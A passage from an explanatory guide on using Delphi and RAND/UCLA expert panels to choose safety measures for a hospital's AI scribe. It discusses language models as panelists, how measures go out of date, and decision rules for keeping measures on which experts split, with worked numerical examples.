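Coulter and colleagues are fairly positive about the RAND method. They report that studies have compared panels from different countries and years, that extreme variation does not occur when organisers follow the method's steps, and that panels vary much less than doctors who decide alone. RAND is one of the two institutions behind the article, so readers might want to weigh this assessment against the kappas of about 0.5 in the parallel panels.

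Researchers can isolate the effect of panel membership by keeping everything else the same. *The Impact of Panel Composition and Topic on Stakeholder Perspectives* compared three online panels that followed the same protocol. One had 60 maternal and child health professionals, one had 60 pregnant or recently pregnant women, and one had 30 of each. Participants rated the seriousness of 11 health outcomes from 0 to 100, then saw and discussed their own panel's results. The study was meant to generate hypotheses about how membership affects changes in ratings. With only one panel of each kind, a modest effect of membership would be hard to distinguish from chance differences in who was recruited.

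A panel's membership may also affect its choices through the feedback that panelists see. In the conference abstract *Core outcome set development*, Macefield et al. (2013) reported small differences in mean scores between groups randomised to different feedback, with a trend for patients' ratings to influence professionals. A small difference in means can still change a decision when the score is near a cut-off, as it did for the RNA statements.

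### Reproducible choices can still be wrong

A panel's choice of measures is reproducible if another panel would choose the same ones, and valid if the measures help the hospital detect or prevent harm. Ten panels could all choose the same benchmark even if it had nothing to do with injuries.

Poor reproducibility limits validity. If two panels give opposite verdicts on whether a measure is worth collecting, one must be wrong, assuming there is a right answer. The two RNA panels differed on at least seven of 28 statements, so at least seven of their 56 first-round verdicts (12.5%) would be wrong. But agreement can't show that the other verdicts were right, because both panels may have made the same mistake.

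Coulter and colleagues cite studies that tested several kinds of validity for RAND panels, including how well ratings fit the published literature and whether they relate to other facts as theory predicts. The strongest tests compared ratings with patients' later outcomes, as in the studies of heart procedures and neck-artery surgery that Fitch and colleagues describe. All of these studies concern medical treatments, and none of the AI panels discussed earlier has published a similar test of its measures.

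The hospital could begin to collect such evidence with little effort. Whenever someone traces an injury to a note, staff could check which measures had given a warning, including any rejected ones that the software still records. A few cases would not prove that the panel chose well, but a serious case that none of the chosen measures detected would be a good reason to reconsider the list.

### Language models as panelists

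Recruiting a second panel is expensive, so an organisation may consider asking language models instead. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026) tried this in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, using an earlier Delphi study on the future of AI in pathology. In that study, 24 experts answered 180 questions on a scale from 1 to 7 and reached consensus on 141 (78.3%).

The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 reworded versions of the questions. They ran each model at three settings of temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and asked every question five times. A question reached consensus if its answers had an interquartile range of at most 1. Every combination of model and temperature reached consensus more often than the experts did, ranging from 83.3% of questions for GPT-3.5 to all 180 for Llama 3, both at temperature 0.

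This is hardly surprising, because each "panel" was one model answering the same question five times, and at temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same answer each time. The models also received no group results and did not revise their answers, so the process left out the main steps of a Delphi. Pantanowitz and colleagues warn that higher agreement between a model's answers reflects its internal consistency and is not evidence that the answers are more valid.

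The 39 questions on which the experts did not reach consensus matter most for a discard rule. GPT-4o and Llama 3 at temperature 0 reached consensus on all 39, and even the least consistent combination did so on 33. A hospital that used one of these models as its panel would have seen almost no sign that experts were divided.

The article reports that the models' answers came closer to the experts' at higher temperatures, on the grounds that fewer questions showed a statistically significant difference. That may partly be an artefact, because five ratings are very few for such a test, and it misses real differences more easily when the ratings are scattered. GPT-4o's median equalled the experts' median on 46.1% of questions at temperature 0 and 46.7% at 0.7, practically no change. The models may also have seen the original study, which was freely available online before the researchers tested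 them.

A standard formula shows why nine similar raters are worth less than nine different ones. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r, the average of n ratings is only as precise as this number of independent ratings:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent raters. With a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to 1.2, so the other eight raters add almost nothing. Human experts who trained together also share errors, but repeated runs of one model share the same training data and its gaps. Using models from several companies would probably help somewhat, though they learn from much of the same published text.

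In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) added Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to a panel of human experts. They first asked the model to reproduce the conclusions of six published consensus projects, on subjects such as insomnia and concussion, using only public evidence from before each project. The model matched 95% of the conclusions. They then gave 20 questions on insomnia to the model and six clinicians, and found 95% agreement on which side of the question an answer favoured.

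The model's reasons were less detailed than the experts' and included less about practical constraints and experience with patients. In a later study of strength training, the model differed from the experts on four of 159 items, all of which called for judgement about a particular context. The hospital needs its panel to supply this kind of knowledge, for example that the night staff share one computer. A model may lack such details even if it was trained on the literature on AI scribes.

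These results probably overstate how well the method works. Telling a model to use only older sources doesn't erase later conclusions from its training. One facilitator prepared the questions, prompted the model and analysed its answers, and both researchers did the work at Google, which makes the model. The final panels of six senior experts reached consensus on more than 90% of items, but the researchers counted varied ratings as "conditional consensus" if the experts' reasons were compatible. They would have found less consensus if they had used ratings alone.

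Agreement with experts would be more convincing on questions with checkable answers. Nello and colleagues describe one such experiment, DeLLMphi, in which several language models forecast events and another model passed feedback between them. DeLLMphi closed about a quarter of the gap between the public's forecasts and those of the best human forecasters. A choice of safety measures can't be checked against known answers in this way. A model that helps choose safety measures may also be judging tests that it or its successor will later take.

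Language models are more useful for tasks other than rating, such as finding duplicates in a list of fifty measures, summarising comments or suggesting clearer wording. In the trial by Nello and colleagues, AI software revised the statements that one panel had not accepted, and two people checked its drafts. The number of accepted statements rose from 13 to 24 out of 28. In the other panel, where people did the rewriting, it rose from 20 to 26. The panels' starting numbers were too different to show which revisions were better, and the researchers did not record how much time the software saved. Panel members can also come to accept a statement because it has become vaguer, so the hospital should check that a reworded measure still covers the harm that worried the panel.

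### How soon a choice goes out of date

Even when a panel chooses well, it chooses measures for the AI systems of its time. RAND panelists rate treatments by the best practice accepted in the year they meet. According to Coulter and colleagues, the US National Institutes of Health treated its consensus statements as historical documents after five years and advised against basing decisions on them. It rarely updated them because a new evidence review and panel cost so much.

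Five years is far too long for AI, which can change quickly. In the pathology study, the researchers collected their answers between May and August 2024 and published them in April 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, one of the models whose answers the three psychiatrists rated. The pathology study's general warning about self-agreement still holds, but its advice on which model and temperature to use was already old when it was published.

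A measure can stop being useful because the AI system performs too well on it. Suppose the hospital checks 200 notes a month and 5% contain a harmful error, so reviewers find about ten. If a new model cuts the rate to 0.2%, they will find none in about two thirds of months. If the rate then doubles to 0.4%, they will still find none in 45% of months and could easily miss the change. The measure is as important as before, but the hospital now needs a much larger sample or a set of deliberately difficult recordings. Developers have the same problem with a benchmark when every new model scores nearly full marks.

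New abilities leave gaps in the list of measures. If the vendor lets the scribe order blood tests as well as write notes, the hospital's list will have no measure of wrong or unnecessary orders, because the scribe couldn't place orders when the panel met. Existing ratings may also become outdated. A panelist who gave the signed-drafts measure a 2 when a signature only filed a note might give it a 9 if the same signature sends an order to the laboratory.

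The hospital should therefore set a review date when it adopts the list, perhaps a year ahead, and review the list earlier if the vendor changes the model, the scribe gains a new function, or a measure stays at zero for several months. If it has kept the original ratings and comments, it can ask the panel to rate only new candidate measures and those whose circumstances have changed, including any that the first panel rejected, instead of repeating the whole Delphi.

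## How to handle important measures on which experts split

Organisers who don't want to discard a split item automatically have several alternatives. The best one depends on why the panel is split and on how much harm could go unnoticed if the measure is left out. Measure A, the drop in accuracy for patients with a strong accent, shows how much the options differ. Six of the nine panelists thought it close to vital and three thought it nearly worthless. Suppose their ratings came from these groups:

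| Group | Ratings of A | Mean | Share in 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1, 2, 2, 8 | 3.25 | 25% |
| Engineers and safety staff | 8, 9, 9 | 8.67 | 100% |
| Patient representatives | 9, 9 | 9 | 100% |

### Discard the measure, or rewrite it

Discarding A takes no further work and leaves room for a measure that everyone supports. This is easiest to justify when another measure covers the same harm. The hospital's count of harmful errors could miss the harm that A measures. Suppose that 5% of patients have a strong accent, and that 12% of their notes contain a harmful error, compared with 4% of other notes. The overall rate is then 4.4%. Reviewers who check 200 notes a month would find about nine errors instead of eight, and nobody would notice that patients with a strong accent face three times the risk.

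Rewriting the measure makes sense if the panelists' comments suggest that they interpreted it differently. If the doctors who rated A low pictured a different clinic than its supporters did, the organisers could name the emergency department in the item, define a strong accent, and replace "accuracy" with the rate of harmful errors. If two of the three doctors then changed their 2 to a 7, the mean would rise to 7.4, with 89% of the ratings high and 11% low, and the new item would pass every rule that the original failed.

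The organisers should keep the old version on the questionnaire and add the new one beside it. Murray Turoff recommends this in his chapter of *The Delphi Method* (eds. Linstone and Turoff, 1975) because votes on policy questions are very sensitive to wording. The hospital can then see whether the doctors changed their minds or only approved of a narrower measure.

Organisers can also ask panelists for better wording early. *Acute otitis externa*, a project on ear infections, invited panelists to suggest clearer wording in the first of three rounds. A late rewrite requires another round, and some panelists may not return for it.

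If the ratings hardly change after a rewrite, another rewrite is unlikely to help. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend checking how much the answers to each question change between rounds, and whether one group's ratings shift while another's stay the same. Stable disagreement is itself a finding, and the hospital then needs a different option.

### Report it as important but disputed

The organisers can list items that have a high median rating but split the panel in a separate group, show every rating, and leave the decision to whoever will use the measures. This keeps those items visible without claiming that the panel agreed on them.

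The policy Delphi, which Turoff introduced in 1969, is designed for issues on which experts split. He describes a policy issue as one with "no experts, only informed advocates and referees", and his method seeks the strongest opposing views on it. The panel supplies the options and the evidence for and against each, and someone else decides. Some sponsors ask for a design that makes consensus less likely.

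A policy Delphi has six phases:

1. Define the issue.
2. List the options.
3. Collect first positions, to find out where people disagree.
4. Ask for the reasons behind the disagreements.
5. Have the panel judge those reasons.
6. Ask panelists to reconsider the options.

In principle this takes five rounds, but organisers usually need only three or four because they prepare the obvious options and arguments themselves. Panelists rate how desirable and feasible each option is, how important each supporting argument is, and how confident they are that the argument is true. The scales have no neutral point because Turoff wanted people to think an issue through until they could take a side, but panelists can always answer "no judgment".

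Rating the arguments separately is the useful part for the hospital. One argument for A is that the scribe makes more errors with strong accents, and one argument against A is that doctors catch those errors before signing. If both camps are confident of the first claim but only the doctors believe the second, the hospital knows to investigate whether doctors do catch the errors.

Organisers also need to identify which items to treat this way. Turoff distinguishes items with two opposed camps from those with ratings spread evenly across the scale, and asks for more comments on both. He also describes a score for polarisation between groups, proposed by J. B. Schneider, which adds up the differences in mean rating between each pair of groups. For measure A, the differences are 5.42, 5.75 and 0.33, a total of 11.5. Measure B, the number of complaints, would score only 1.5 if doctors rated it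 6, 7, 7 and 7, engineers and safety staff 7, 7 and 8, and patients 7 and 8. The score does not reflect a split that runs through every group, because the group means are then similar. In that case, Turoff suggests comparing individuals instead.

In 1970, the US Office of Emergency Preparedness and RAND ran a policy Delphi on civil defence. For some of the roughly 70 items, panelists chose between "should" and "should not", and they wrote the strongest arguments they could for the various sides. In an earlier exercise in San Mateo County, California, around 80 residents voted on options for county government. The exercise showed where they disagreed but didn't explore why, which Turoff considered its main shortcoming.

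The work can be considerable, since somebody has to condense what the panelists write, and the civil defence panelists produced about eight times as much material as they had received. Turoff also found that people with strong views often assume at first that their opponents have misunderstood the problem. They begin to argue carefully only in the third round, when they see that the other side still disagrees. A RAND/UCLA panel rates only twice, so it may stop before that happens, although opponents can answer each other directly at its meeting.

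A "disputed" group can also become a place to put difficult decisions and forget them. The hospital should name the person who will decide on each item and set a deadline.

### Use comments to explain the ratings

Grant and Smart (2024), in *ROMPER*, describe how to combine the IPRAS test with a systematic analysis of panelists' comments. They developed the method for American state policies on opioids, including laws on access to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. One panel rated how well each policy would work, and a second rated how acceptable, feasible, affordable and fair it would be.

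Panelists rate each policy from 1 to 9 and explain their ratings. In the second round, they see a chart of the group's answers, with their own marked, and a summary of the main reasons for low, middle and high ratings. They can also read every comment, sorted by rating, and discuss the results anonymously on a message board. They then rate the policies again.

The researchers use IPRAS to test the final ratings for disagreement. They label an item "uncertain" if there is disagreement, and "moderate" on a criterion such as feasibility if there is no disagreement and the median is 4 to 6. Unlike the original RAND/UCLA classes, these labels separate items that split the experts from items with middling ratings and no disagreement.

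A researcher groups the comments from all three rounds by policy and criterion, orders them by rating, and reads them several times. The researcher then gives each point in a comment a short label and collects the labels into summaries and broader themes. A second researcher checks the work. The results go into a policy profile, a short table for decision-makers with the ratings beside the reasons for them.

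This would help with A because the numerical test may miss the split. With interpolated percentiles, IPRAS shows no disagreement on A, so A would count as highly important. A chart in Grant and Smart's style would show a median of 8 and a bar from 4.4 to 9, which readers could easily mistake for mild variation among supporters. But anyone who reads the comments in order of rating, lowest first, will start with three doctors' objections to the measure.

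The printed instructions for IPRAS need a correction. They define asymmetry as 5 minus the centre, which is negative when ratings are high and so lowers the threshold. For B, where the spread is 0 and the centre is 7, the printed threshold is 2.35 + 1.5 × (5 − 7) = −0.65. The spread is above this, so an item that nearly everyone rated 7 would show disagreement. The next step in the instructions, checking whether the spread divided by the threshold is above 1, gives the opposite answer. The formula works as intended if asymmetry is always positive, and the researchers' own software may have calculated it that way.

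After two studies with this method, 84% of the panelists who answered a feedback question agreed at least slightly that the discussion had influenced their final ratings. But 59% found the discussion round tedious. Each round took about an hour, and panelists received $300 for completing all three. Most panelists were researchers rather than people with direct experience of the policies, so the comments may have left out some reasons that matter to the people affected. The hospital should make sure patients with strong accents can comment on A, because doctors are unlikely to raise those patients' reasons for them.

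### Keep severe-harm measures unless the panel agrees to exclude them

Most consensus rules put the burden of proof on a measure's supporters, but the hospital can shift it to the opponents when the potential harm is severe. Panelists would first say whether the measure could reveal a failure that might kill or permanently injure someone. If so, the measure would stay unless the panel agreed it was unimportant.

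*Development of a core outcome set for clinical trials*, a protocol for choosing the core outcomes of trials on a common skin cancer, has an exclusion rule that the hospital could borrow. The rule removes an outcome if at least 70% of participants rate it 1–3 and less than 15% rate it 7–9. On a panel of nine, removal would take at least seven low ratings and no more than one high one. A has three low ratings and six high ones, so it would stay.

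The best argument for this rule is that leaving out a necessary measure could let a fatal fault continue, while including an unnecessary one wastes some staff time and the hospital can drop it next year.

However, this exclusion rule gives small minorities as much power as a discard rule does. Two supporters can keep a measure that seven people oppose, just as three opponents can remove one that six people support under the count test. The surgical safety panel used a similar test for exclusion and excluded nothing in two rounds. People who want a measure will also be tempted to call the harm it detects severe, since almost any error in a medical note could kill someone in some circumstances. The hospital could limit the protection to measures of severe harms that no other measure on the list would detect.

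### Let one affected group keep a measure

A panel can also keep an item because the people at risk strongly support it. This protects patients' views when professionals outnumber them. Several core-outcome projects have used or planned such rules.

*coreSCD*, on sickle cell disease, normally kept an outcome only if at least 70% of all voters rated it 7–9. In the first two rounds, it also kept outcomes that at least 70% of patients rated 7–9, so that the in-person meeting could discuss them before any were eliminated. It dropped this exception in the final round, so patients' votes alone could get an outcome discussed but could not secure its place in the set.

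*Protocol for the development of a core outcome set for stillbirth care* went further by including an outcome if over 70% of at least one group rated it 7–9 and less than 15% of at least one group rated it 1–3. The exclusion rule was the same with the two rating ranges swapped. Read literally, these rules let the same outcome qualify for both inclusion and exclusion, as A would if all four doctors rated it 1–3 and everyone else rated it 7–9.

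The rule also proved too lenient. According to *A Core Outcome Set for Stillbirth Care*, it would have sent more than 77 outcomes to the consensus meetings. After the second round, the researchers consulted their steering committee and adopted a stricter definition with a threshold of over 75%. The protocol had allowed for this by listing stricter rules in advance.

Other projects use groups to make inclusion harder. For its online rounds, *TREatment of ATopic eczema (TREAT) Registry Taskforce* requires at least 70% support in every group. Its final meeting uses a simpler rule, under which an item passes if less than 30% of participants rate it below 7. *Dental antibiotic stewardship* requires at least 70% of all participants, including at least one from each group. These rules lead to different results for A:

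| Rule | Result for A |
|---|---|
| At least 70% of patients rate it 7–9 | Kept for discussion, with 100% of patients |
| Over 70% in one group rate it 7–9, and under 15% in one group rate it 1–3 | Kept for discussion |
| At least 70% in every group rate it 7–9, and under 15% rate it 1–3 | Not included, with 25% of doctors |
| Less than 30% of all participants rate it below 7 | Not included, with 33% |
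| At least 70% of all participants support it, including one from each group | Not included, with 67% overall |

The hospital has to justify giving one group this power. Khodyakov and colleagues advise against weighting some panelists' answers more heavily without evidence that this improves the results. A patient-support rule has a similar effect, but its justification is that patients bear the harm and so have a claim to be heard, whether or not they predict errors better than engineers do.

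That justification fails if the representatives don't belong to the affected group, and the hospital's two patient representatives may both speak without a strong accent. With only two representatives, a single rating of 6 also cuts the group's support for a measure to 50%. The hospital would do better to ask ten or more affected patients about A separately, and to use the rule to guarantee a discussion, as the sickle cell researchers did.

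### Use a pair of measures

If each camp has a defensible reason to track something different, the hospital can collect a measure for each. Supporters of A want the scribe to work equally well for everyone, while the doctors who oppose it may care more about the total number of patients at risk. Reporting only the gap in accuracy between groups could mislead both camps. Suppose accuracy falls from 98% to 92% for most patients and from 90% to 88% for those with a strong accent. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 4, even though the scribe got worse for everyone. If the hospital reports each group's accuracy beside the gap, both camps can see what they care about.

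None of the panels described here chose paired measures to settle a dispute. The closest published support comes from Jafari and colleagues, whose three psychiatrists judged chatbot responses from different clinical outlooks. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before rating, then reporting the ratings by outlook instead of averaging them. A developer could apply the same idea to measures, for example by counting separately how often a chatbot says it is an AI and how often it directs people to professional care.

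Keeping both measures uses two of the ten places on the list, and if their results move in opposite directions, it only postpones the argument. Before collecting the results, the hospital should decide which measure could lead it to suspend the scribe. The system's purpose may help with that decision. Jafari and colleagues suggest that an evaluation of a specialised tool, such as a crisis hotline, could give more weight to experts whose outlook suits the tool's work. This is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because any given user may be curious or in danger.

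### Adopt it provisionally

When a dispute is about facts, the hospital can collect data on the measure for a few months before deciding. It should first ask both sides what result would change their minds. The three doctors might accept A if harmful errors were at least twice as common in notes for patients with strong accents. If no result would persuade them, their objection is probably about values, and a trial is unlikely to settle it.

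The trial also has to be large enough. If reviewers check 100 notes for each group and find harmful errors in 12% and 4%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from less than 1 percentage point to about 15, so even a threefold difference is barely distinguishable from none. If 5% of patients have a strong accent, a random sample would need about 2,000 notes to include 100 of theirs, so the hospital should select their recordings deliberately. It could also count misheard words, which are much more common than harmful errors, but it would then have to show that those mistakes matter.

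None of the panels described here has reported a trial that settled a split item.

A provisional measure can easily become permanent because nobody reviews it. To prevent this, the hospital can set an end date after which the measure stops unless a named person renews it. If the measure tracks a severe harm, the hospital may prefer to continue it until somebody decides to stop it.

### Weigh the two possible mistakes

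A simple decision rule can help the hospital decide whether to keep or drop a measure on which experts split. Let p be the probability that the measure is useful, c the cost of keeping a useless measure, and L the loss from omitting a useful one, minus what it would have cost to collect.

Expected loss from omitting it = p × L

Expected loss from keeping it = (1 − p) × c

Keeping it is better when the first number is larger, which is the case when

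p > c ÷ (c + L)

If L is 10 and c is 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The hospital should then keep any measure with more than a 9% chance of being useful, even if it is probably useless. A discard rule does the reverse when it removes a measure that two thirds of the panel consider close to vital.

The share of supporters (67% for A) is not a reliable estimate of p, because the panelists rated importance and nobody has checked how often measures with 67% support turn out to be useful. The panelists may also make the same errors. Using the share as p with a threshold of 9% would hardly shorten the list, since a single supporter on a panel of nine (11%) would be enough to keep any measure.

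It would be better to ask panelists directly for a probability, such as how likely A is to reveal, within two years, a serious problem that the other measures miss. The organisers should keep the individual answers, because an average can hide a split, as it could in the study of 272 experts. The hospital can later compare the answers with what happened, although it will need many measures and several years to learn whether its panelists' probabilities are accurate.

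The threshold also depends heavily on how the two losses compare:

| L compared with c | Keep the measure if p is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as large | 33% |
| 5 times as large | 17% |
| 10 times as large | 9% |
| 100 times as large | 1% |

Two panelists can therefore agree that A has a 30% chance of being useful but disagree about keeping it. One who thinks L equals c would drop it, while one who thinks L is ten times c would keep it. The formula can't settle that dispute, but it shows that more evidence about the scribe's accuracy might not either.

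A bad measure can also give false reassurance, which can do more harm than the time it wastes. The hospital might test A with actors reading a script in a quiet room, find no drop in accuracy, and stop worrying about accuracy with real patients in a noisy emergency department. Suppose collecting a useless measure does 1 unit of harm, and there is a 30% chance that it gives false reassurance, which does another 20. The expected harm is then c = 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7. With L still at 10, the threshold rises from 9% to 41%. Keeping a measure when in doubt is therefore reasonable only if the measure is unlikely to mislead.

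### When the list has a fixed length

Panels apply the rule to each measure separately, so thirty measures can pass when a hospital can collect only ten. Core-outcome projects have dealt with this by raising their cut-offs. In *Core outcome set for symptomatic uncomplicated gallstone disease*, 21 outcomes met the usual 70% and 15% rule. The researchers then raised the requirement to more than 95% of ratings in 7–9. They did this after the third round without knowing which outcomes it would affect, so they couldn't favour particular ones. The dental project's planners may also raise their threshold if more than five outcomes count as critical.

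Blinding protects against favouritism, but a 95% cut-off removes every split item. On a panel of nine, it requires all nine people to agree, so one opponent can remove a measure that the other eight consider vital.

A ranking avoids this. For each measure, the hospital calculates the expected gain from keeping it:

expected gain = p × L − (1 − p) × c

It then keeps the measures with the largest gains until the list is full. In this invented example, there is room for three:

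| Measure | p | L | c | Expected gain | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors in notes | 0.9 | 20 | 3 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Notes that leave out an allergy | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 8.9 | Yes |
| A: drop in accuracy for strong accents | 0.5 | 12 | 2 | 5.0 | Yes |
| B: complaints about notes | 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 2.2 | No |
| Drafts signed without changes | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 0.9 | No |
| Average length of a draft | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 | No |

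Without a limit, the hospital would keep the first five. With the limit, A takes the last place instead of B. Nobody on the panel opposed B, but A would reveal a more serious problem if it worked. A now has to beat B as well as justify its cost, so the probability it needs rises from 14% to 30%. If L, the loss from omitting A, were below 6.4 instead of 12, B would take the last place.

The ranking assumes that all measures take about the same effort. If they don't, the hospital can rank the measures by gain per hour, which usually gives a good list, though not always the best one.

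Measures can also overlap, so the hospital should recalculate the remaining gains after each choice. Once reviewers are comparing notes with recordings to count harmful errors, they could also mark which patients have a strong accent, which would make A much cheaper. But if they check 200 random notes a month and 5% of patients have a strong accent, they would see only about ten such notes a month, and any difference would take a long time to show. The hospital would still need to deliberately add some recordings of patients with strong accents.

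### What to disclose about each split item

A reader of the final report should be able to tell what divided the panel and who settled the matter. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend anonymous quotations that illustrate dissenting views. Jafari and colleagues want developers to disclose which experts' perspectives shaped a system, and to acknowledge that other outlooks exist. For A, the hospital could publish an entry like this one:

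| Information | Example for A |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | Difference in the rate of harmful errors between patients with and without a strong accent, in emergency department notes |
| First ratings, for the original wording | Doctors 1, 2, 2, 8; engineers and safety staff 8, 9, 9; patient representatives 9, 9 |
| Final ratings, for the new wording | Doctors 1, 2, 3, 8; all others unchanged |
| Reasons for keeping it | The overall error rate can hide a much higher risk for a small group |
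| Reasons against | Doctors correct these errors before signing, and reviewers cannot define a strong accent consistently |
| Result under the rule set in advance | No consensus |
| Decision | Collect for six months, with extra recordings from patients with strong accents |
| Who decided | The patient safety committee; the vendor had no vote |
| What would change the decision | Errors less than twice as common for patients with strong accents |
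| Review | A named safety officer, on a fixed date |

In this example, the rewrite barely changed the ratings, so the committee chose a trial. The entry should also include any change to the consensus rule and whether the people who changed the rule had already seen the results.

The organisers have to protect panelists' anonymity when they publish ratings by group. If there are only two patient representatives and both gave a 9, readers can tell how each voted. Colleagues who know that a doctor supports A could also recognise her from the single 8. The hospital can combine small groups in the public version, or ask panelists before the first rating whether they agree to this level of detail. Reasons need similar care, because a comment about a particular incident may identify its author even without a name.
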